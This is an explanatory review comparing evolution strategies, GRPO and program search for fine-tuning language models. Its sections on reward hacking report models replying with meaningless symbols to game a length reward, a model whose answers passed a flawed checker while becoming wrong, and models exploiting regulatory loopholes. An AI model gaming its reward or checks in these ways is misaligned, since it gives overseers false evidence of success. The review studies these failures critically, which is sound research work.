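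This leaves only 1,792 numbers to search in the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model has 28 layers, and ESSA adapts four matrices in each. Each adapter has two narrow matrices with eight singular values each, which gives 28 × 4 × 2 × 8. CMA-ES draws a few dozen candidate sets of singular values, the chatbot answers a batch of prompts with each set, and CMA-ES uses the scores to choose the next candidates.

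The safety experiment is the Mistral-7B comparison described earlier. ESSA reached a higher reward than GRPO, but GPT-4o preferred each chatbot 12% of the time and called the rest ties. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. At each step of ESSA's search, 32 candidates answered 100 prompts each.

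The ties are weaker evidence than they look. Both chatbots started from the same checkpoint, and GPT-4o compared them only with each other. If neither had changed much since that checkpoint, most comparisons would also have been ties. A comparison with the starting model would have shown whether this was the case.

ESSA's higher reward may also be partly due to the settings of the GRPO run. Korotyshova and colleagues publish results for nine learning rates on school mathematics, instruction following and competition mathematics, but not on HH-RLHF, where GRPO used a rate of 0.00001. On school mathematics with an adapter of the same rank, GRPO reached 78.9% accuracy at that rate and 82.3% at the best one.

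The second preference experiment gives more information about how the chatbots changed. It used Llama-3.1-8B, prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and a larger reward model. Both runs lasted four hours.

| Measure | Starting model | ESSA | GRPO on the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| Change in average reply length | – | +19% | +15% |
| Entropy of the text | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
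| Share of two-word sequences that are distinct | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Size of the change to the adapter, relative to its size after supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Here GRPO achieved a higher reward than ESSA at all three adapter sizes tested. Replies grew longer under both optimizers, and slightly more so under ESSA despite its lower reward. Reward models often favour long replies, and if this one does, changing the optimizer didn't remove the bias.

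The difference in entropy is much larger. ESSA achieved 78% of GRPO's gain in reward with 7% of GRPO's increase in entropy. The GRPO chatbot's word choices were far less predictable than the starting model's. This may mean more variety or more odd text, and neither entropy nor the count of distinct word pairs distinguishes the two. ESSA and GRPO also ended at different rewards, so a fair comparison would use an earlier GRPO checkpoint with a reward of about 2.9.

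If ESSA does keep the chatbot closer to its starting point, the cause may be that it adjusts so few numbers. It changes only the strengths of the adapter's directions (the singular values), while GRPO could also change the directions themselves. To separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of the parameters, a researcher has to run GRPO on the singular values alone.

### The optimizer or the coordinates?

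Korotyshova and colleagues ran this control on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one set of problems and tested it on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 others. The starting checkpoint scored about 0.42. GRPO on the singular values reached 0.510 at best, with a rank-16 adapter. ESSA reached 0.723 with a rank-2 adapter, which has an eighth as many singular values. The team concludes that the choice of coordinates alone can't explain ESSA's results.

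The gap is large, but several features of the control make it hard to interpret. ESSA used 1,080,000 scored replies, while the GRPO runs used between 204,800 and 245,760. For every adapter size, GRPO did best at a learning rate of 0.01, the highest of the nine tried, so a higher rate might have done better. At rank 2, training at the three lowest rates reduced the model's score from 0.398 to zero. Very small steps should hardly change a model, so these runs may have had a technical problem unrelated to the choice between gradients and random search.

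A better-controlled comparison used five derivative-free optimizers on the same singular values, with the same number of scored replies for each. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Optimizer | How it uses the scores | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | 0.780 | 0.420 |
| CMA-ES | Moves towards the best candidates and adapts the shape of the noise | 0.867 | 0.706 |
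| Plain evolution strategy | Moves towards the best candidates, with equal noise in every direction | 0.893 | 0.736 |
| Augmented random search (ARS) | Tests changes in both directions and combines the most promising | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| Random search | Samples candidates without learning a search distribution | 0.842 | 0.636 |
| MeZO | Steps along a two-sided estimate of the slope | 0.826 | 0.472 |

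CMA-ES came third on both tests, so learning the shape of the noise isn't necessary for a good result. It does help early on. On held-out problems from the competition training set, CMA-ES reached 0.732 after about 2,000 candidates, when ARS was still at 0.516, but ARS later overtook it. The team tuned the step size for each of the other optimizers but used one fixed initial value for CMA-ES.

This table is evidence against treating "gradient-free" optimizers as a single category. On MATH500, ARS improved the model by 33 percentage points and MeZO by 5. Any two of these optimizers might also differ in how they change a chatbot's refusals, and an experiment with only one of them couldn't reveal this. Random search is the most interesting for the question of dependence because simple versions of it don't estimate a gradient. It beat MeZO on both tests, at least in this small space around a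 good starting model.

The instruction-following results also depend on which gradient method ESSA is compared with. On IFEval, ESSA beat GRPO on the adapter by about seven percentage points. But PPO and an online version of DPO, which also use gradients and trained adapters of the same rank, scored 55.9%, slightly more than ESSA.

### What gradient descent still supplied

ESSA's small search space works only because gradient descent has already produced a capable model. Korotyshova and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They used gradient descent to train it on the digits 0 to 5, and then to train an add-on for 6 to 9. In the last stage they adjusted only the add-on's singular values, and random search did about as well as gradient descent. When they started from random weights instead, random search improved much more slowly than gradient descent.

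The search still works without the exact directions from supervised fine-tuning. With random directions around the same fine-tuned chatbot, 37 steps of search raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.7% to 82.3%, compared with 83.8% when the search used the original directions. The amount of fine-tuning data also made little difference. After the search, models that had seen 5% of the data scored 71.0% on MATH500, and models that had seen all of it scored 72.1%. The search seems to need a model that can already do most of the task, and backpropagation produced every such model in these experiments.

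The fine-tuning can come from another task. The team fine-tuned a chatbot on instructions like those in IFEval, then used ESSA to raise its HelpSteer2 reward. It did only modestly worse than a chatbot trained on HelpSteer2 throughout. The gap was larger when they fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 and then used ESSA on the IFEval-style task, probably because HelpSteer2 doesn't teach strict formatting. Both chatbots did better than one that had no fine-tuning before the search.

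The reward models in the HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 experiments were also trained with gradient descent, so we can't infer from the results how well a chatbot would learn human preferences if evolution strategies had to train the reward model too.

### The price of a score

The number of scores ESSA needed varied widely between experiments. On IFEval, ESSA used about 14 times as many as GRPO and 34 times as many as PPO. On HelpSteer2, it used fewer than GRPO, 126,000 compared with 163,840.

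A developer may accept the larger number of scores if each one takes little compute. In one test with 128 graphics processors, ESSA brought a 32-billion-parameter model to a target accuracy on MATH500 in 20 minutes, while GRPO took 153. With 16 processors, ESSA took 206 minutes and GRPO took 394. ESSA benefits from extra processors because each can test a different candidate. On 128 processors, it generated eight times as many replies per step as GRPO in almost the same time. But the team did not increase GRPO's batch size when they added processors, so many of the processors were underused. A larger batch might have narrowed the gap.

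A program computed the mathematics reward for ESSA, and scoring took less than one second of a 236-second step. A large reward model would take much longer, and Korotyshova and colleagues warn that running one could cancel the savings from avoiding backpropagation. If the best available judge is slow, such as a person or a model that writes out its reasoning before scoring a reply, an evolution strategy may be possible but impractical. Developers might then choose a faster but less accurate reward model, so changing the optimizer would also make the objective worse.

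### How little these experiments test safety

Korotyshova and colleagues used GPT-4o as a stand-in to measure whether people would probably prefer the new replies. They didn't report how often each chatbot refused dangerous requests, how often it refused harmless ones, or whether it resisted attempts to bypass its training. One chatbot could have become more helpful and less careful while the other did the reverse, and GPT-4o might still have preferred each 12% of the time.

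The GPT-4o comparison at least used a judge that hadn't supplied the reward. This guards against a chatbot that has merely learned the reward model's mistakes, but not against mistakes that GPT-4o shares with the reward model, such as a preference for confident or lengthy answers. Comparing typical replies also reveals little about rare ones. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand, several hundred test prompts would often miss it.

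*EvoPref* (2026) uses evolutionary search to find a varied collection of aligned seven-billion-parameter models. It includes safety in the score by using Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, alongside reward models. The paper acknowledges that these scores capture alignment imperfectly and proposes adding human feedback during the search. It also warns that a search for variety could turn up harmful models along with good ones, so developers would have to inspect the models before deploying any.

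## What changes when the optimizer changes and the reward does not

ESSA's experiments don't show whether two chatbots that earn similar rewards behave alike. They could differ in whether they exploit flaws in the reward and in how well they keep abilities it doesn't cover. In the published comparisons, evolution strategies led to less reward hacking than GRPO but usually damaged other abilities more. Both findings come from a few experiments on fairly small models, and most of those experiments changed more than the optimizer.

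### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues tested reward hacking by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer more briefly. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's reply and the shortest correct answer. They trained on only two questions, "Solve: 3 + 5 =" and one about whether penguins can fly. The reward depends only on length, so "7" and "#" earn the same maximum reward on the first question as the correct answer, "8".

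Both optimizers ran for 1,000 iterations and generated 30 replies to each question per iteration. The team ran every setting four times and tested the models on eight new questions. Models trained using GRPO with a KL weight of 0 or 0.01 sometimes hacked the reward by replying with nonsensical symbols, and larger KL weights prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy never hacked the reward, even though it had no KL penalty. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85. A reward of 1 means a perfect match in length, and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters.

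| Optimizer | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | KL weight 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy | Noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
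| Evolution strategy | Noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows describe fewer than four runs each. This may be why GRPO seems to have stayed closer to the starting model without a penalty than with one, although the runs vary enough that the difference could be due to chance. The evolution strategy gave much more consistent rewards. GRPO with a lower learning rate stayed close to the starting model, but its replies hardly got shorter.

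According to Qiu and colleagues, the evolution strategy avoided hacking because the weights near a hacked solution seldom earn a high reward, so the solution scores poorly when the reward is averaged over them. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. A researcher could add the evolution strategy's usual noise to the weights of a GRPO model that had learned to reply with symbols, and see whether its reward falls. The reward may not fall if the model has firmly learned to answer every question with "#".

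The explanation also applies only to narrow hacks. If a reward model favours long replies, as ESSA's may have done on HelpSteer2, slightly longer replies score slightly better almost everywhere, so the score still rises with length after averaging over nearby weights.

Twelve runs without hacking (three noise levels, four runs each) is also a small sample. If the evolution strategy had a 10% chance of hacking the reward in each run, all twelve runs would still be clean 28% of the time. The conciseness experiment is weak support for Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. It used one model and one hand-written reward, and it didn't test whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

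### Optimizing a flawed reward for longer

A reward can also be a good guide at first and become a bad one as optimization continues. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with their "gold" and proxy reward models, and they fitted a separate curve for each optimizer. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each optimizer. The change in the gold score is then roughly

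best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

On both curves, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and returns to its starting value at 16. Reaching 4 takes about 150 samples per reply and reaching 16 would take about 24 million, so a developer would run out of money before the gold score fell that far. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at about 7.4 and then declines slowly, but the KL divergence can keep growing for as long as the developer keeps training. An evolution strategy also changes the weights, but we can't assume that it follows the same curve as PPO.

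Later studies found similar declines elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports one for DPO at high KL divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found the same trade-off in legal reasoning, where answers got worse partly because the model switched to a different kind of output, which the paper calls strategic abstention.

Most remedies that researchers have tested improve the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that Gao and colleagues reduced over-optimization with larger proxy models and more preference data, though neither eliminated it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model over several rounds of RLHF. Over-optimization decreased each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

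Some hacks are so common in the starting model that averaging over nearby weights would probably offer no protection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a flawed automatic checker. Before this training, about 56% of the model's replies were hacks. After only 320 sampled replies, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs followed this pattern. The study didn't try an evolution strategy, but nearly every altered copy of the starting model would also have hacked the checker, and the copies that did so most often would probably have scored best.

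In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared several search methods on exploitable rewards. They took 32 real regulations in which people had found loopholes, and removed the amendments that later closed them. A language model then proposed strategies for doing well under the old rules, without being told to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored the results. A second model judged whether each strategy used a loophole that the amendments had closed. Each search method could generate the same number of strategies.

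| Search method | Changes the model's weights | Known loopholes found | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | 54% | 84% |
| Repeated prompting, with each discovered loophole closed | No | 43% | 79% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | No | 53% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 61% | 91% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, but best-of-n found seven-eighths as many without changing the model. Evolutionary search did about as well as best-of-n, although its strategies were less feasible than those from reinforcement learning, scoring 1.9 out of 4 compared with 2.8. The search exploited the rules even without gradients. But the evolutionary method recombined and mutated text, not weights, so the experiment doesn't test the idea that averaging over nearby weights protects against hacking.

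### Forgetting

In the conciseness experiment, the evolution strategy also had the lower KL divergence, which Qiu and colleagues took as a sign that the model had kept its earlier abilities. They measured the divergence on eight short questions similar to the training questions. Two other groups have since tested the models on unrelated tasks and found more damage under evolution strategies.

The first paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, January 2026), trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Under the evolution strategy, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500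 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

Abdi and colleagues also failed to reproduce the evolution strategy's lead on Countdown, although they used Qiu and colleagues' code for it. GRPO scored 56.4% to the evolution strategy's 53.0% on the Qwen model, and 37.6% to 15.2% on Llama-3.2-1B. Qiu and colleagues had reported a similar evolution strategy score on the Llama model, 16.8%, but a best GRPO score of only 14.9%. So at least on this model, the two studies' results differ mainly in the GRPO scores, and Qiu and colleagues may have compared their method with a weak baseline.

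The study tracked forgetting in only one model and on one benchmark, which can't show whether the model lost, say, its ability to refuse. Abdi and colleagues list KL regularization among the safeguards that protect GRPO from drift. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, so the objective may account for part of the difference in forgetting.

Hoy and colleagues removed that problem in April 2026 by setting GRPO's KL penalty to zero. They trained Qwen3-4B in turn on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry, and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short texts). After each task, they also tested the model on two benchmarks unrelated to the training, MMLU for general knowledge and IFEval for instruction following.

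| Test | Starting model | After four tasks, evolution strategy | After four tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% (−3.7 points) | 78.3% (+0.8) |
| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% (+2.2 points) | 78.4% (−1.3) |

The model trained with the evolution strategy lost general knowledge, measured by MMLU, but became slightly better at following instructions, measured by IFEval. The MMLU result is more reliable because the benchmark has about 14,000 questions and the score fell after every task. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so each change in its score comes from about ten prompts. GRPO's IFEval score had also been rising until the last task, when it dropped by more than three points.

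Performance on the earlier training tasks varied between runs. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy under the evolution strategy fell from 74.5% just after training on it to 64.9% at the end, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Under GRPO it rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single repeat with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under the evolution strategy and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

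Hoy and colleagues measured off-task drift by dividing how far each stage of training moved the model's answers on the three other tasks by how far it moved the answers on the task being trained. A ratio of 0 means only the trained task changed, and a ratio of 1 means the others changed as much on average. The ratio was 0.533 for the evolution strategy and 0.228 for GRPO. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.407 and 0.108, so the difference could be due to chance.

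Individual results vary just as much. The KL divergence of 0.62 mentioned earlier, for the effect of mathematics training on chemistry answers, is an average of 0.27, 0.31 and 1.28. All three are far above GRPO's corresponding values, which were at most 0.02. But in one GRPO run, training on chemistry moved the BoolQ answers by 4.4. A developer who trained only one model with each optimizer could have reached the opposite conclusion about which causes more drift.

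On Countdown, the first task, the evolution strategy changed the answers less than GRPO did (0.21 compared with 0.38). This agrees with the result of Qiu and colleagues, who also measured KL divergence only on questions like those used in training. The same training run can therefore appear to change the model a little or a lot, depending on which prompts the researcher uses to measure KL divergence. A limit such as "stop when the KL divergence reaches 5" can catch this kind of drift only if the measurement includes unrelated prompts.

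### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes with a simple model of what an evolution strategy does when the reward gives it no guidance. Suppose the reward doesn't depend on the weights at all, and the altered copies' scores differ only by luck. Normalized scores have a variance of 1, and so does the noise added to each weight (before scaling by σ). With N copies and a learning rate of α, the update therefore changes each weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. After T independent steps the variance is α²T/N, and adding this up over all d weights gives

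squared distance from the starting weights ≈ α² × d × T / N

In the experiment, α was 0.00075, d was about 4 billion, T was 100 steps per task and N was 30. The squared distance should therefore be 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500, and the distance 86.6. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28. The formula also fits the later tasks, where only the total number of steps changes.

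| After training on | Steps so far | Distance from the formula | Measured, evolution strategy | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula doesn't contain the reward, so a developer could calculate the distance before training and would get nearly the same answer for a reward for honesty, a reward for short replies, or random scores. The useful part of the update is too small to noticeably affect the total distance.

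During the first task, a typical weight moved by α√(T/N), or about 0.0014, slightly less than the noise of 0.0015 that the algorithm added to each weight when it made copies to test. Those copies still answered questions well enough for their scores to guide the search, so it isn't surprising that a model changed by a similar amount still works. After four tasks, the typical change was about 0.0027, nearly twice that noise, and the drop in the model's MMLU score had grown.

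According to the formula, a developer who wants to reduce drift can halve the distance by using four times as many copies or a quarter as many steps. Halving the learning rate also halves the distance for the same number of steps, but it slows learning by the same factor. If the run then needs twice as many steps, the distance falls by only about 30%.

GRPO doesn't follow the formula. It left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for the evolution strategy. Hoy and colleagues mixed the two models' weights in different proportions, for example a quarter from one and three quarters from the other, and tested the mixtures on the four tasks. They still found no loss barrier between the models, meaning that accuracy didn't collapse for any of the mixtures. Some mixtures did better than either original model.

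The absence of a barrier supports the idea that most of the evolution strategy's movement is in directions that don't matter for the trained tasks. Those directions may still do harm elsewhere, since the evolution strategy lost 3.7 points on MMLU, which was not one of the four tasks. A researcher could test whether the movement affects safety by giving the same mixtures dangerous requests. If two models scored equally well on the four tasks but refused at different rates, the difference would not have shown up in the reward.

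### Drift or overfitting?

Large movement of the weights may not be the cause of forgetting. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that a small share of the larger weight changes produced the gains on the trained task, and most of the other changes contributed little. With suitable training settings, the models largely kept their other abilities even though their weights moved far. Ba and colleagues think the earlier results reflect overfitting to small training sets, since Abdi's and Hoy's groups both used only 200 examples per task.

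Overfitting and drift both predict that forgetting will get worse as training continues after the score has levelled off, as it did on HellaSwag. They differ on the effect of more data, so a researcher could test them by training one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, with the same learning rate, number of copies and number of steps. By the formula, both models would move the same distance. If only the model trained on 200 examples forgot, the distance couldn't be the cause, but if both forgot equally, overfitting would be an unlikely explanation.

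Ba and colleagues also found that the optimizer affects the range of answers a model gives. They compared the optimizers with equal compute, mostly on models trained on GSM8K. GRPO gave the larger average improvement when models had one attempt at each problem, but the evolution strategy did better on average when they had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. In 15 of 18 comparisons among the models trained on GSM8K, GRPO left the model worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts, because the model put more probability on a few approaches and lost others that sometimes worked.

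GRPO also changed entropy more than evolution strategies did in two experiments. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, entropy fell sharply during GRPO training and changed little under the evolution strategy. On HelpSteer2, Korotyshova and colleagues found that GRPO raised entropy much more than ESSA, a different kind of evolution strategy. Entropy moved in opposite directions under GRPO in the two experiments, which also used different rewards, so neither optimizer has a fixed effect on entropy.

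Keeping a wide range of answers is useful in mathematics but could be a drawback for safety. Suppose a chatbot complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time before training. If training leaves this rate unchanged, an attacker who asks 32 times has a 28% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An optimizer that concentrates on the most common behaviour might remove this rare compliance, but it might equally remove rare refusals from a chatbot that usually complies. Ba and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, so both possibilities are untested.

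### Robots with a few hundred trainable numbers

The random-walk formula predicts little drift when there are few parameters to adjust. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, tested such a case with a robot policy, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and an instruction. They froze the model and trained only 8 to 384 numbers, using either CMA-ES or GRPO, to make the arm carry objects higher without failing its tasks more often.

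To prevent hacking, the reward weighted each moment in proportion to how far the arm moved horizontally. If it had simply averaged the arm's height, the robot could have earned more by holding an object in the air without moving it. The weighting is part of the objective, so this protection works with either optimizer.

The team trained on two tasks and used eight others to test what the robot had forgotten. The results below are for 256 trainable parameters.

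| Measure | Before training | CMA-ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra height, putting a bowl on a cabinet | – | 120 mm | 85 mm |
| Extra height, putting a bowl on a plate | – | 135 mm | 44 mm |
| Success on the two trained tasks | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Success on the eight other tasks | 96% | 24% | 54% |

Both optimizers badly damaged the other tasks, even though a random walk in 256 dimensions is tiny compared with one in four billion dimensions. Adjusting only 256 numbers doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, because each one affects many of the model's weights. The two robots succeeded almost equally often on the trained tasks, so a developer who tested only those would have missed most of the damage.

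CMA-ES raised the arm further and made larger changes to the weights, so comparing the finished robots is not entirely fair. Tcheng and Zhu therefore scaled down each update until success on the other tasks recovered to 90%. They measured the remaining gain in height in units of the unmodified robot's normal variation, about 22 mm on the trained tasks. With 256 trainable numbers, GRPO kept a gain of 1.65 units and CMA-ES kept 0.45. With 96, GRPO kept 0.45 and CMA-ES kept 0.81. In general, CMA-ES was competitive with few trainable numbers and GRPO was better with many.

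Tcheng and Zhu think CMA-ES has more trouble finding useful directions as the number of parameters grows, because it learns only from the ranking of its candidates. This fits their results, but they ran each setting only once, and CMA-ES used 2.4 to 4.8 times as many practice attempts as GRPO. Both objectives rewarded height and required a 90% success rate, but CMA-ES used a fixed penalty for falling short, while GRPO adjusted its penalty during training.

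### Other differences between the runs

Few of these comparisons changed only the optimizer. The table lists differences in the KL penalty, the amount of training and other factors that could have affected each result.

| Comparison | KL penalty | Amount of training | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, short answers | Only in GRPO, except for the runs with a weight of 0 | 1,000 iterations and 30 replies per question for both | Greedy replies for the evolution strategy, sampled replies for GRPO |
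| Abdi and colleagues | Possibly in GRPO; none in the evolution strategy | Same batch size and number of replies; similar number of updates | Different software for each optimizer |
| Hoy and colleagues | None | 100 steps per task for the evolution strategy, 20 passes through the data for GRPO | Different numbers of scored replies |
| Ba and colleagues | None | Equal computing cost | 32 altered copies or 8 replies per prompt |
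| Tcheng and Zhu | None | More attempts for CMA-ES | Different penalties for failed tasks |

The number of scored replies differed most in Hoy and colleagues' study. At each step of the evolution strategy, 30 copies of the model answered 200 prompts, giving 6,000 replies per step and 600,000 per task. GRPO sampled eight replies to each of the 200 prompts in each of 20 passes, for a total of 32,000. The evolution strategy therefore had about 19 times as many scores to learn from, but also far more chances to overfit to the 200 prompts. Training it for fewer steps would reduce both overfitting and random drift, so its lower MMLU score may be partly due to the length of the run.

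The number of trainable parameters is less of a problem here than it was for ESSA. Hoy and colleagues trained every weight with both optimizers, and Tcheng and Zhu trained the same small set of parameters with both. In Liu and colleagues' loophole experiment, by contrast, only reinforcement learning changed any weights, so its lead over evolutionary search may have come from training the model at all.

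## Program search guided by a learned evaluator

Evolution strategies and GRPO both adjust a neural network's weights. Program search instead changes text, either source code or a language model's prompt. Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so there is no gradient to follow, and the search can only try different versions and compare their scores. If the scores come from people's preferences, program search is a harder test of preference-based methods than replacing GRPO with an evolution strategy.

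### How the search works

Current systems all repeat the same loop, which *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages. A database stores candidate programs and their scores. The system picks one or more as parents, usually favouring those with high scores. A language model reads the parents and writes a modified program. The system then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. Many systems also split the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, which helps keep the programs varied.

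Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve can't modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the user also marks which parts of the program may change. AlphaEvolve then writes a prompt containing the task, some high-scoring programs and their results. A language model replies with a diff, a list of lines to remove and add. AlphaEvolve applies the diff and scores the result. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it can also consider properties such as program length when deciding what to keep, to preserve variety.

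One run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Bäuerle and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians, who set up more than 2,300 experiments in three months and published several papers on what they found.

The search works without gradients, but it needs a score that separates near misses from worse failures. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search soon found the easy solutions and then stalled, because all failed attempts to use fewer planes scored the same. He and the developers discussed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges. An evolution strategy has the same problem when its noise is so small that all the altered copies earn identical rewards.

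*GEPA* (2025) applies a similar loop to prompts. It collects records of a language model's attempts at a task, including its reasoning and tool use. A language model then describes what went wrong and proposes a better prompt. GEPA keeps a Pareto frontier, meaning every prompt that no other prompt beats on every problem. If one prompt is best for algebra and another for geometry, GEPA keeps both and can combine their lessons. The paper reports higher final scores than GRPO achieved with 24,000 attempts. Because GEPA doesn't change the weights, removing the prompt restores the original model, so GEPA can't cause the lasting off-task drift that weight changes can.

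### Where preferences can enter

AlphaEvolve's best-known results come from problems where a program can score solutions exactly, for example by checking whether a mathematical construction is valid. We can therefore infer little about learned preferences from most of what we know about program search. Preferences can guide the search if a person, a language model or a reward model does the scoring.

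The oldest approach is interactive evolution, which Hideyuki Takagi surveyed in 2001. Picbreeder, a website from later that decade, let visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Liang and colleagues' EvoMaestro gives experts similar control over programs. An expert can ban a program from becoming a parent, ask for two programs to be merged, or suggest a change in plain language. One of the paper's co-authors used it for about 16 hours over a week to improve a program that routes traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the best program, which scored about 44,000, was using less than half of its permitted running time. He suggested using the rest, which raised the score to 44,500. A merger raised it to 45,000, and the final best was 45,800. Nobody ran the same search without him, so his contribution is uncertain. A separate study with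 12 participants measured how well they understood the search, but not whether their programs were better.

Human evaluation is slow, so several systems use a language model as the judge. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), Zhao, Yang and colleagues have a model split a request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. A program's score is the share of requirements that the judge marks as met. On a set of software tasks, the search met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best existing coding system. That system differed in many other ways, so the judge may not be the reason for the improvement. On two of the other benchmarks, the judge also gave the final scores, so programs that merely exploited its biases would have looked like progress.

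*Duel-Evolve* (2026) prompts a model to choose the better of two candidates and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the model's choices. The search reached 94% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, more than 20 percentage points above the next best method. According to the paper, the method will amplify any consistent bias in the model's judgments, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

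Search guided by a trained reward model is the closest equivalent to RLHF, and the evidence here is weakest. *MaxCode* (2026) trained a reward model to predict how much faster a piece of code could become, and used it to guide a search for faster code. The reward model gave limited help. *MaxCode* suggests this is because such predictions are inherently hard and because the search produced code unlike the reward model's training examples.

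### Evolving a reward from people's votes

The best experiment with human preferences is *REvolve* (2024), by Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues. They wanted a simulated car to drive in a way people would consider good, which is difficult to write down as a formula. GPT-4 wrote reward functions as short Python programs, with separate terms for qualities such as smoothness. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate driver on each reward function. Ten volunteers per generation each watched 20 pairs of 30-to-40-second driving videos and picked the better driver in each pair. They also ticked boxes for what they liked and disliked.

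The team turned the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The search kept a new reward function if its driver's rating was at least the average for its island. GPT-4 then used the volunteers' comments to modify or combine the remaining functions. The search ran for seven generations of 16 reward functions and took about 1,400 comparisons in total.

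New volunteers compared the best drivers from each method. Eureka is an earlier method that keeps only the best reward function in each round. "Automatic" means a hand-written formula replaced the volunteers.

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human expert | 1586 |
| REvolve with human votes | 1575 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 |
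| Reward written by experts | 1397 |

Taken at face value, the 46-point gap between the two versions of REvolve means that people would prefer the version with human votes about 57% of the time. That version also came first in tests with a running humanoid and a robot hand. But the volunteers supplied comments as well as votes, so we can't tell which helped. Training took a lot of computation, and the team ran each search with only two random seeds. The driving was also less robust than the ratings suggest. In a new environment with heavier traffic, a driver trained on REvolve's best reward lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000.

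*ICPL* (2024), by Yu, Tan and colleagues, needed far fewer comparisons, 49 in total. In each of five rounds, a volunteer watched six videos of simulated robots and picked the best and the worst, and a language model then rewrote the reward code. For a humanoid meant to jump like a person, one volunteer passed over a robot that got off the ground by lifting one leg and chose one that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. Later rounds produced a two-legged jump, which 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred to the best result obtained without feedback between rounds.

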